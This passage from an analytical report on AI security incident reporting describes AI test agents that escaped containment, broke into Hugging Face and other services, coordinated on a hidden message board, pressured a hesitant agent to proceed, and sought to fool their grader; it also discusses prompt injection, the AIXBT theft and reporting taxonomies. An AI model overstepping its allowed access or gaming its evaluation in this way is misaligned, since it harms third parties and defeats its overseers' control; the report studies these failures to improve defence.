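Other organisations recorded the event while its source was unknown. A breach record by the security company UpGuard, dated 20 July, lists the source as an unknown, unauthorised third party. On 21 July, the day OpenAI named its own models as the source, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) described a cyberattack by an automated agent. Both entries matched what Hugging Face had announced, but anyone who copied them without checking for updates would still list the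 attacker as unidentified.

The companies also revised their own accounts. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the companies date them, because readers can then see what each company knew at the time.

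### What Hugging Face did before it knew the source

Hugging Face responded as it would have to any hostile outsider. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Nearly all of this would have been right whoever was behind the attack. Hugging Face needed to change credentials and look for leaks whatever the motive, because the agents had posted its credentials where hundreds of other agents could read them, and one had copied some private data into a public dataset.

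Knowing that the intruder was an AI system helped the investigation. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

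Hugging Face wrongly suggested that the agents came from either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It did not consider that a developer might be running its own models with the safeguards deliberately reduced.

The legal position became less clear once OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that nobody knew whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer-crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

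The lesson for other companies also changed. The security vendor Secure Blink had read the first disclosure as the clearest public evidence yet that "machine-speed offensive tooling" had moved from research demonstrations to real incidents. After 21 July, the case was still evidence of what such agents could do to a company's network, but not that any criminal had them. OpenAI expects criminals to have them soon, but that forecast belongs in a separate part of a threat report from the account of what happened.

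None of the published accounts shows that not knowing the attack's source slowed Hugging Face down. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, three days before its announcement. The effect at OpenAI is less clear, because agents were still attacking its research systems on 19 July and gained administrator access to a cluster that day. Connecting the two cases earlier might have prevented this, but nobody has established that it would have.

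### The alerts OpenAI had already seen

The classifications made on 27 June and 5 July probably mattered more. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. At most companies, an unexplained scan of the internal network would suggest an intruder, but these responders could attribute the scan to a test, which may have reassured them too much.

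By 5 July the agents had overloaded that server and put it out of action, and responders found that the agents had also gained administrator control of it. OpenAI treated this as an ordinary compromise. It rebuilt the server, removed a shared credential, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The repairs were sensible, but like the corrected link filter in the EchoLeak example, they closed only one route, and the models still had the same reason to look for another.

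OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

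OpenAI now has software that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine OpenAI's response or confirm the claims in its report.

OpenAI changed its response once it knew that its models had attacked another company. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. A company that believed it was dealing only with a hacked server would have no reason to take these steps.

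### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, was that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded otherwise, because the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves within hours of setting up their main message board and so did not need to steal them.

But the agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a grader that would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that would show how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

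OpenAI partly accepted this in its publications of 26 August. In the summary, it explains that most of the agents already had the right flag and were worried about the grader, but in the technical report it still describes them as searching for solutions online. Both motives were probably present. The agents did download a private dataset from the related test, and there is no reason to expect about 700 agents to share a single purpose.

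How to prevent similar attacks depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only trying to get answers, keeping the answers out of reach would have removed much of the incentive. If they were mainly trying to fool the grader, OpenAI also needs to look at tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Such tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

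Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This fits the evidence on motive but could make the agents sound more innocent than they were. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Willison files the case under "accidental cyberattacks". The attack was an accident in the sense that OpenAI didn't intend it, but it differs from a traffic camera misreading a shirt because the agents recognised that what they were doing was wrong.

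The finding about motive has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them too long for a person to read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any important removals. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's model. Even so, they had far more of the agents' reasoning to work from than OpenAI could have studied by 21 July, one day after it linked its agents to the attack.

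### The four questions

The attack hit the servers that process datasets at Hugging Face, and then the company's internal systems. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service.

**Which weakness did the attacker exploit?** The weaknesses at Hugging Face were conventional. Users had left access tokens exposed online, and flaws in the processing software let a malicious dataset read secrets and run code. Hugging Face calls one of these flaws a "template injection", which is easy to confuse with prompt injection. In a template injection, a server runs code hidden in a text template, and no language model needs to read it. The security company Elastic described the attackers' path as familiar and pointed to existing detection rules that cover it.

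The other systems had similar problems. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technical chief as saying the customer had left its application open to anyone on the internet, much like the exposed clusters in the ShadowRay attacks. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the third-party software on OpenAI's internal server. Willison (2026) found eight CVE numbers in the release notes from Artifactory's maker, so the existing system for vulnerabilities handled this part of the case normally.

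OpenAI also had to deal with another root cause, its models' behavior. Training had rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and both behaviors had become more common. This is a weakness in a model, but no attacker exploited it, so it does not make the case an AI security threat as this report uses the term.

The agents' influence on one another comes closer to an AI security threat. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Text that gets a model to act against its original instructions closely resembles a prompt injection, but here the sender was another agent in the same company's tests.

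AI agents carried out the whole attack quickly, so the advice on responding faster to AI-enabled attacks applies here too. But the term "AI-enabled attack" does not quite fit, because nobody was using the agents as a tool against Hugging Face.

There is no evidence that any person intended harm. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states, "No human directed the attack." The OECD article's comparison of four fields, set out at the start of this report, requires a malicious actor for both cybersecurity and AI security. If that actor has to be a person, the intrusion belongs to neither field and counts only as a matter of AI safety. That would be an odd way to classify a break-in that exposed passwords and private code and forced Hugging Face to rebuild the servers. A form that asks for the attacker's intent would cause the same difficulty.

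OpenAI wrote that the behaviour of agents does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The procedure will specify who has to be involved and who may stop a test. On 27 June, such a procedure might have brought the alert to someone who understood the messages between agents.

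An incident database can record the unauthorised access separately from who wanted it. Hugging Face's record could state that an intruder gained access through flaws in dataset processing, that the source was unknown, and that nobody had established a motive. On 21 July an editor would have changed the source to "AI agents under test at OpenAI" and added that no human was known to have ordered the intrusion. The weakness and the urgent repairs would have stayed the same. A linked record for OpenAI, like Anthropic's for GTG-1002, would describe the failed containment and the models' behaviour.

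### Who found out, and from whom

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but some of the others affected may have depended on OpenAI to tell them. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It was still finding such cases and promised to notify the services' owners directly. Its August report names Modal but calls another service "Organization 1", so that service's customers cannot tell from the report that it concerns them. OpenAI found no harm at Organization 1 beyond the misuse of one user's account.

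OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). April is when the tests began, not when Anthropic noticed the breaches or told the victims, so the date does not prove that the company was slow. But the public did not learn of the breaches until the end of July, and before then an organisation that found unexplained activity in its logs would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's test.

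The classification could also determine whether a developer has to report at all. On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, the bill would require reports only of certain serious events, such as a loss of control over a model, and only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had announced the intrusion. Its wording would let a developer argue that an attack like this one needs no report because it began in a structured test, even though it damaged someone else's servers.

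## The argument for separate AI security reports

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. Bieringer and colleagues doubt that such additions can work for attacks on AI, and argue in their 2025 position paper *Mind the Gap* that attempts to adapt existing reporting to AI security are "doomed to fail". In their view, vulnerability records such as CVE's suit a different kind of weakness, and general AI incident reports leave out the attacker.

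Pustozerova and colleagues list a 2026 version of *Mind the Gap* as appearing in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held in Munich that March. Four of them also worked on *Mind the Gap*.

### The seven differences

The argument rests on seven ways in which AI security differs from conventional cybersecurity:

1. Models and training data are often trade secrets. The simplest way to document an attack is to rerun it on the original system, but an insurer that published its repair-cost model for this purpose would be giving the model away.
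2. Nearly all models share the same weaknesses. Evasion works against models that sort things into categories and models that predict quantities, so readers learn little from a report that one more model can be fooled.
3. Attacks on AI could be much more frequent. Every altered input can be a new attack, and researchers know dozens or even hundreds of methods for producing one.
4. Defences are immature. Engineers can prove that some small models resist certain altered inputs, but for most larger models it is hard even to test whether a defence works.
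5. The origin of a weakness is hard to find. A model that misbehaves may have learned from corrupted data, inherited damage from another company's weights, or come out of faulty training code.
6. Models are versatile. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a driverless car and nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.
7. The line between the two fields is blurred. A thief can copy a model's files or imitate the model through queries, and the victim may record only that somebody stole it.

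### Secrecy, versatility and numbers

Outsiders also cannot read the source code of most conventional commercial software, but they still find and describe flaws in it. Aim Labs did this with EchoLeak, and other companies could learn from its account without seeing Copilot's model. Secrecy was a bigger obstacle in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has locked away the weights of its research model and nobody outside the company can rerun the attack. But a bank that has suffered an ordinary intrusion does not let outsiders rerun it on its network either.

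Bieringer and colleagues call a reused model "fundamentally more versatile" than a code library, which programmers also import into many different products. This is a difference of degree, since a flaw in a library can also be serious in a hospital's software and trivial in a game. CVSS already lets each organisation adjust a score to its own systems. EchoLeak would have been nearly harmless in an assistant that could read only public web pages, so a report has to describe what the model could reach. The description field of a CVE record has room for this.

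Whether there will be as many incidents as expected depends largely on how one counts them. Hugging Face reported one incident, although the attackers' log held thousands of events. Both Ray campaigns exploited the same flaw, which has one CVE number. If the insurer's chatbot received 5,000 versions of one malicious prompt, the insurer could likewise file one report. If the chatbot refused them all, the insurer would have nothing to report under Bieringer and colleagues' own definition, which requires harm.

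They also concede that conventional incidents are currently more common. Ordinary flaws already strain the existing system. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* puts the number of disclosed vulnerabilities at roughly 21,000 in 2021 and nearly 50,000 in 2025, though part of the rise probably reflects better disclosure. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, complained of a "seemingly unending deluge of vulnerability reports" from researchers using language models, in a message that Greg (2026) answered on an Openwall mailing list. If volume is a reason to build a new system, that reason covers conventional flaws too.

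### Weaknesses without a complete repair

Shared weaknesses and immature defences are a better argument for separate reports. Conventional flaws can also be widespread or stay unfixed for a long time. Bieringer and colleagues write that programmers can fix most conventional bugs, and cite an article on Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that a great many websites used. Ray's missing authentication had no fix for about two years. Both flaws could be repaired completely, though. Installing the corrected library removed Heartbleed from a website, and Anyscale could have added authentication at any time.

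Nobody knows how to do this for prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers who get ten attempts succeed about 50 percent of the time. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the others, that chance would be

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.07

A responder who tested such a model once would have about a 93% chance of seeing the attack fail, and might conclude that the model was safe.

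Other attacks on models raise a similar problem. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how disclosure policies would apply to typical machine-learning flaws. Lohn and Hoffman warn that a patch often fixes a flaw only partly, and may be expensive or make the model perform worse.

Unlike most software flaws, prompt injection has no complete fix, so security teams manage it as they do phishing. A report on a prompt injection should state that the owner has reduced the weakness without removing it. A CVE record that lists a fixed version can easily give the impression that the weakness is gone, but an extra field would correct this.

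### Causes that may be impossible to prove

An investigator has to find out which weakness caused an incident and who exploited it. Both can be difficult in conventional cases. Public databases disagree about what type of weakness the Ray flaw is, and Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its servers before it knew whose agents had exploited them. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the use of AI may even have helped investigators, because Anthropic could read the attackers' requests.

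A poisoned model would be much harder to investigate, and none of these incidents is known to have involved one. In ordinary software, an investigator can usually point to the faulty code. If the insurer's model undervalues repairs to one make of car, someone may have corrupted the training photographs, or the photographs may have included too few cars of that make. Bieringer and colleagues cite research suggesting that even an input that triggers the wrong answer may not prove that anybody planted the behaviour. This may be a difference in kind, but the evidence comes from laboratory work, not from a reported incident.

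Agents make causes even harder to trace. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a group of agents may fail because of how they interact, even when every model works as intended. The text that misled an agent may also exist only while the agent is running, so no reporting system can recover it unless someone stored it.

Of the claims made for separate reporting, the incidents best support the claim that the line between AI and cybersecurity threats is blurred. EchoLeak exploited both kinds of weakness, and ShadowRay was a conventional attack that might have left a damaged model behind. But this overlap is an awkward argument for separate reporting, because responders would have to choose a reporting system before they knew the cause. If they chose wrongly, the report might go to people who couldn't act on it. A single form with room for several weaknesses would avoid that choice.

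### What Bieringer and colleagues would change

Since nearly every model has the known weaknesses, Bieringer and colleagues want reports to concentrate on which ones attackers exploit. A developer cannot test every possible input, but can start with the kinds that attackers have used. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities already serves a similar purpose for conventional flaws. The paper's proposed reporting body would accept vulnerabilities as well as incidents. If it accepted only weaknesses that attackers had exploited, it would have excluded EchoLeak, which apparently only researchers ever used, and developers of similar assistants would have had no report to learn from.

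Ideally, each report would also establish the root cause and state whether the attacker exploited the AI or got around conventional security. The ShadowRay and EchoLeak cases show why this is good advice. To protect trade secrets, the owner of a model could demonstrate the same cause on a public model with different data. In the paper's example, a certain string of text makes a language model repeat sensitive training data. The owner would show that the string, or one like it, has this effect on a public model, and other developers could then test their own models. But the demonstration is useful only if the owner has found the right cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be hard or impossible.

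The paper also proposes changing how disclosure works. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but waiting achieves less when no complete fix exists. The paper therefore suggests that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches called "disclosure datasets". Developers could use each batch the next time they strengthen their models, and could restrict access in the meantime. A batch of prompts from the GTG-1002 campaign would have helped other developers look for the same deception on their own services. It would also have been useful to criminals, especially if most models share the weakness. Who receives a batch and when matters as much as its contents, but the paper leaves open how to implement responsible disclosure for AI.

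An independent body would receive all these reports. It would check demonstrations on substitute models without revealing whose model had failed, and give researchers controlled access to the data. Bieringer and colleagues are wary of using a national agency because in April 2025 MITRE warned that US funding for the CVE database was running out. They also decided against insurers, though they accept that insurers may have a legitimate interest in the data.

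Such a body might have connected the Hugging Face and OpenAI investigations sooner if both companies had promptly sent it their evidence. It could also help people who discover jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many developers offer no official channel for reporting them. Where one exists, a confidentiality agreement usually prevents the finder from telling governments or other developers, and each developer grades severity by its own rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that they usually covered copying a model through queries but usually did not cover jailbreaking.

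Collecting sensitive reports in one place would create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company that has a duty to report just to force its secrets into the report. Publishing only totals would not fully prevent this, because an attacker who knew the rules could file carefully chosen reports and use the published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident.

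The proposals also conflict with one another. Because Bieringer and colleagues expect many incidents, they want reporting to be quick, with as little human checking as possible. But they also want other organisations to be able to tell whether an attack would work on their systems, so they ask for much more detail than CVE does, including the exact model, its training, its intended use and its guardrails. Companies could copy some of this from existing documentation, but not the root cause, which took skilled people days or weeks to establish in several of these incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that wider mandatory reporting could burden both companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to review each report by hand.

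### What general AI incident reports leave out

*Mind the Gap* also rejects using general AI incident reports for security. These reports start from the harm, and Bieringer and colleagues object that the reports' 29 fields, derived from the OECD's framework, do not describe the attacker or the attacker's capabilities.

The paper's companion article on the OECD website, which compared safety with security, explains why this information matters. If attackers already know a trick well, defenders should warn everyone. If hardly anyone knows it, a public warning may help more attackers than defenders, so it can be better to keep the trick secret until the owner has repaired the system. Defenders can't make this decision using only a record of who was harmed.

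Aim Labs and Microsoft chose to wait in the EchoLeak case. In the GTG-1002 case, a report focused on harm could have listed the victims and their losses without mentioning a server address, a stolen login or the speed of the intrusion. After the Hugging Face attack, a capability field would also have been more useful than an intent field, because on 16 July the company could already describe much of what the intruders were able to do but had no idea what they wanted.

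The companion article takes a milder position than the paper. It suggests either leaving security incidents out of the OECD framework or adding security fields that people complete only when they apply, and notes that the second option suits the framework's flexibility. It also warns against the opposite mistake of demanding attack details when a product has hurt someone by accident. Because it may be unclear at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability, the article calls for a clear way to pass safety incidents to the security team.

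### Whether adaptation has to fail

To show that existing reporting systems cannot be adapted successfully, Bieringer and colleagues would need to identify something that only a separate system could record. Most of what they find missing is information that existing forms could add fields for, such as the attacker's capability, the model's version or the guardrails that failed. Some of the other obstacles are scientific. If nobody can prove that a model was poisoned, a new organisation could not record the cause any better than the CVE Program can.

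The paper's slogan, "doomed to fail", is incompatible with its less certain argument. Bieringer and colleagues call CVE and CWE insufficient "in their current form" and write that it "remains undetermined" whether gradual adaptation can cope with AI security incidents. They do show that the current forms omit facts that defenders need, which the EchoLeak record confirms.

Other researchers have seen similar differences but drawn different conclusions. Lohn and Hoffman argue that traditional disclosure must adapt. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes a specialised process for AI, but one that covers algorithmic flaws in general, not only security vulnerabilities. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues recommended that the organisations behind existing reporting schemes expand them to cover agents. This is a notable concession, because four of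 the group had worked on *Mind the Gap*. They do not say when a company should use a traditional security report and when it should use one designed for agents.

A better reason for some separation is to make clear who does the work. Bieringer and colleagues observe that people in organisations tend to assume security is another team's job, and that with AI it is often unclear whether the security team or the engineers who built the model should respond. A body devoted to AI security would at least have staff who could not pass the problem to another team. It might fit within the existing system, since the CVE Program already has an AI working group.

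EchoLeak was a fairly easy test for that system, because one company ran the product and could fix it for every customer. If thousands of companies had adapted a poisoned model, someone would have to trace the damage through all the products built on it, including many whose makers might not know which model they started from.

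## Record formats for AI security incidents

Tracing a poisoned model through other companies' products is easier if each company has recorded where its model, training data and code came from. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy of AI security incidents includes a reporting form that covers these details. In late 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, chose the taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard, so companies may eventually use a similar form.

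### What goes into a record

The taxonomy has two kinds of record. A vulnerability record has 17 fields and describes a weakness and the AI system that has it. An incident record has 18 fields and describes one event. Each incident record lists the vulnerabilities that probably caused the event, and each vulnerability record lists the incidents the weakness has led to.

Incident records and vulnerability records can link many-to-many. If the same prompt injection works on the insurer's chatbot and on a bank's, two incident records link to one vulnerability record. If an attacker used a prompt injection and a faulty link filter to extract the insurer's data, one incident record links to two vulnerability records. A vulnerability record can also have no linked incident record, as it would for EchoLeak, which apparently only researchers exploited.

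These are the main fields:

| Subject | What the reporter enters | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, exact version and, if possible, the weights | Vulnerability |
| Supply chain | Origin of the training data, weights and code, and any changes to them | Vulnerability |
| Attack | The method, and whether the attacker targeted only the model | Vulnerability |
| Access | Who could reach the model, its inputs and its data | Incident |
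| Defences | Measures in place, whether the attacker got past them, and any fail-safe | Incident |
| Intent | Evidence that somebody deliberately targeted the system's security | Incident |
| Harm | Who or what suffered, and whether the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability | Incident |
| Other systems | Whether the same thing could happen elsewhere | Incident |

For a language model, the reporter also enters the system prompt. The system prompt, the model's version and its guardrails would give an AI engineer most of the information missing from EchoLeak's CVE record.

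The field recording whether the attacker targeted only the model comes closest to separating AI security threats from conventional ones, but it is too coarse. The answer is no for EchoLeak, because the attack also needed a faulty link filter and a window that loaded images automatically. The answer is also no for ShadowRay, although those attackers did not need to deceive a model at all. Sorting records by this field would group the two cases together. Marking each linked vulnerability as AI-specific or conventional would be more useful.

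### How well the form worked in tests

In mid-2024 the researchers held calls of 30 to 60 minutes with twelve experts in fields such as AI security and governance, and asked each what they wanted a report to contain. Half wanted the type of model, and half wanted the attacker's intent. Only one suggested access rights, which are among the most useful facts for telling a stolen login from a deceived model. The researchers relied on a rule from usability research that about ten people are enough, but that rule was developed for finding faults in a product's design and may not work as well for deciding what a report should contain.

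Two of the researchers then used a draft to code 16 incidents, and changed several questions as a result. Next, three of them independently coded five incidents from existing databases. To measure how far they agreed, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that two people share by the number of different tags they used between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose two people code the insurer's leak. Both enter "language model", "in operation", "customer records", "confidentiality" and "prompt injection". One adds "financial loss" and the other "violation of privacy". They share five of the seven different tags used, so the index is 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.71.

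This is also the mean agreement that Bieringer and colleagues report for the five incidents, with scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at about 0.55, roughly what two people would score if they shared five tags out of nine. The researchers conclude that language models should only assist human coders. They do not say which version of ChatGPT they tested, and a newer one might do better.

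A score of 0.71 is encouraging for free-text answers, but it comes from only five incidents, coded by three people who had helped write the paper. The index also weights every tag equally. If the two people coding the insurer's leak agreed about the harm, but one entered "prompt injection" and the other "stolen password", they would share five tags out of seven and score 0.71, even though they would send the insurer's engineers to different systems.

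In the actual test, the coders disagreed most about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, and the researchers know of no standard method for judging this.

The scores measure agreement on tags for incidents that the researchers had already chosen. They do not measure whether people agree that an incident belongs to AI security, which the start-up engineers and the survey participants had trouble deciding. The researchers could test this by giving coders a mixture of prompt injections, stolen passwords and accidents, and asking them to pick out the AI security incidents.

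### What the definition leaves out

In the taxonomy, an event is an AI security incident only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights (including intellectual property), property, communities or the environment.

Cybersecurity definitions usually also include events that could have caused damage but did not. Suppose someone uploads doctored photographs to corrupt the insurer's repair-cost model, and an engineer notices before the new model is used. The attack affected the integrity of the training data but harmed nobody, so it is not an incident under this definition. The insurer could still file a vulnerability record for training on photographs from strangers. But only the incident record has fields for defences, so the insurer would have no obvious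 place to describe the check that caught the attack, which other companies might want to copy.

Requiring harm excludes the thousands of malicious prompts that a public chatbot may refuse. Including near misses only when the attacker got past at least one defence would also exclude most of these prompts, but would still include the doctored photographs.

The definition also does not mention an attacker. If a power cut stopped a hospital's diagnostic model and delayed a patient's treatment, the hospital would lose availability and the patient might be harmed. Bieringer and colleagues rely on the intent field to keep such accidents out of the collection, so a program that selected records using the definition alone would include them.

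The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents, systems with several models or components, or offensive uses of AI. These exclusions rule out many of the best-known recent cases. PromptLock and the GTG-1002 intrusions were offensive uses, and agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. Even EchoLeak may be excluded, because Copilot combined a language model with a search system and a filter. In early 2026 the researchers were collecting feedback from another 20 experts to extend the form to agents.

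### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025, it sent an attacker about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $100,000, from a wallet it used for model portfolios. An article on the OECD's AI website lists the theft as an AI security incident, but accounts differ on whether the attacker exploited the AI.

According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, but the agent's maintainer, rxbt, publicly denied that anyone had tricked it. rxbt said a hacker had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer.

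The agent's post is weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what happened. The agent also apparently put the loss at only 30 ether. After the maintainer's denial, the agent stopped claiming it had been baited and promised better security after a move to new servers.

The maintainer was in a better position to know, but had an interest in defending the agent. AIXBT has its own cryptocurrency token, which was down more than 21 percent that day, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The Block noted that there was no detailed technical explanation yet, but thought the attacker had apparently coaxed the agent with social media posts and gained unauthorised control of part of its operations. It did not rule out a scam.

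The maintainer's account is more likely because it is specific and fits the team's repairs, but it comes from a single interested party and leaves out how the hacker got into the dashboard. The next table fills in the taxonomy's main fields for each explanation.

| Field | If the attacker broke into the dashboard | If the attacker tricked the agent with public posts |
|---|---|---|
| Linked vulnerability | Weak access control on the dashboard | The agent acts on instructions in strangers' posts |
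| Attack | Unauthorised access, then two queued replies | Prompt injection |
| Only the model targeted? | No | Yes |
| Attacker's access | The same as an operator's | The same as any member of the public |
| Defences passed | The dashboard's access control | Any filter on incoming posts |
| Fail-safe | None reported | None reported |
| Intent | Deliberate | Deliberate |
| Harm | Loss of about 55.5 ether | Loss of about 55.5 ether |
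| Security impact | Integrity | Integrity |
| Other systems exposed | Those with the same flaw in their dashboard | Agents that read public posts and control money |

The entries for intent, harm and security impact are identical, so a report has to include the vulnerability, attack and access fields for another company to know what to check.

The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys. These repairs make sense after a break-in, although the team also needed to find out how the hacker got in. The repairs would not stop someone from tricking the agent with a post. To stop that, the team would have to prevent the agent from moving money in response to what strangers write. A cap on transfers would have reduced the loss in either case. So would requiring a person to approve large payments, as long as nobody could give that approval from the same dashboard.

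The two explanations may overlap. If the queued replies passed through a language model, which then ordered the transfer, the hacker used a prompt injection after breaking in. The record should then link to both vulnerabilities. The dashboard vulnerability would still be the root cause, because an agent is supposed to follow its operators' instructions and the model could not distinguish the intruder from an operator.

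### How databases recorded the theft

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* has "Alleged Fraudulent Prompts via AIXBT Dashboard" in its title, and according to its description, the attacker reportedly infiltrated the dashboard first. The entry cites one article, Cryptonews' *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025). An automatic classifier placed the incident under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", so a count of attacks on models based on this category would include a theft that the maintainer blames on a break-in.

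The OECD's incident monitor also mentions the dashboard. Its AI-generated entry, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), classes the theft as an AI incident because misuse of an AI system led directly to a financial loss. This classification is reasonable whichever explanation is true, because the OECD defines AI incidents by the harm caused, not the weakness exploited.

The narrower label "AI security incident" does not settle the matter either. Both explanations meet the taxonomy's definition, because an unauthorised transfer affects the agent's integrity and the owner lost property. The OECD article can therefore correctly call the theft an AI security incident, even if the weakness was entirely conventional. Strictly, though, the case falls outside the taxonomy, which does not yet cover agents such as AIXBT.

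The form has no field for how certain the cause is. A reporter could link the incident to the dashboard flaw and write in the comments that only the maintainer has confirmed it. But comments are hard to search, and anyone exporting records in bulk would probably lose the warning. A field with a short list of options, such as "confirmed", "claimed by the victim" and "disputed", would be more reliable.

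Much of the vulnerability record would also be blank, because the news accounts do not give the model's version, system prompt or training data. Some people who gave early feedback on the taxonomy called it bureaucratic and complained that a reporter might not know some of the information or might not want to share it outside the company. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations can use a subset of the fields and copy many answers from a model card, the developer's description of a model. They have not decided which fields should be compulsory. For AIXBT, the attack and access fields would have been more useful to other companies than a complete history of the training data.

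### A common record with a security extension

Someone reporting the AIXBT theft that morning could have said how much money was missing, but probably not whether anyone had tricked the agent. The OECD article proposes extra security fields that are filled in only when they apply, which suits this situation.

The general record comes from OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Standards bodies have since started turning it into formats that computers can exchange. ETSI calls its version AI Common Incident Expression, or AICIE, and has divided it into three parts:

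- Part 1 is a directory format for finding reports and databases.
- Part 2 is the common record, based on the OECD framework.
- Part 3 is the security record.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) explains the division. While preparing the standard, ETSI's committee found that people need fundamentally different information for AI safety and AI security. Part 1 also lists legal duties to report. Its directory does not contain incident reports. A government agency, for example, could publish an entry with the name, address and contact details of its incident database, and other organisations could copy the entry into their own directories.

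ETSI modelled this system on GCVE, a decentralised scheme for numbering vulnerabilities. No central office runs it, so an organisation can join without waiting for permission. But Bieringer and colleagues want a governing body to oversee the labelling of incidents, much as designated organisations assign CVE numbers. Without one, two databases might record the AIXBT theft under different titles, and a researcher who combined them would count it twice.

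Part 1 defines a unique identifier for each incident, which would help with this problem, but the common record in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has no field for it. A reporter could put the identifier under additional information, where software might not look for it. The identifier will matter more once there is a separate security record, because somebody will have to connect the two records of the same event.

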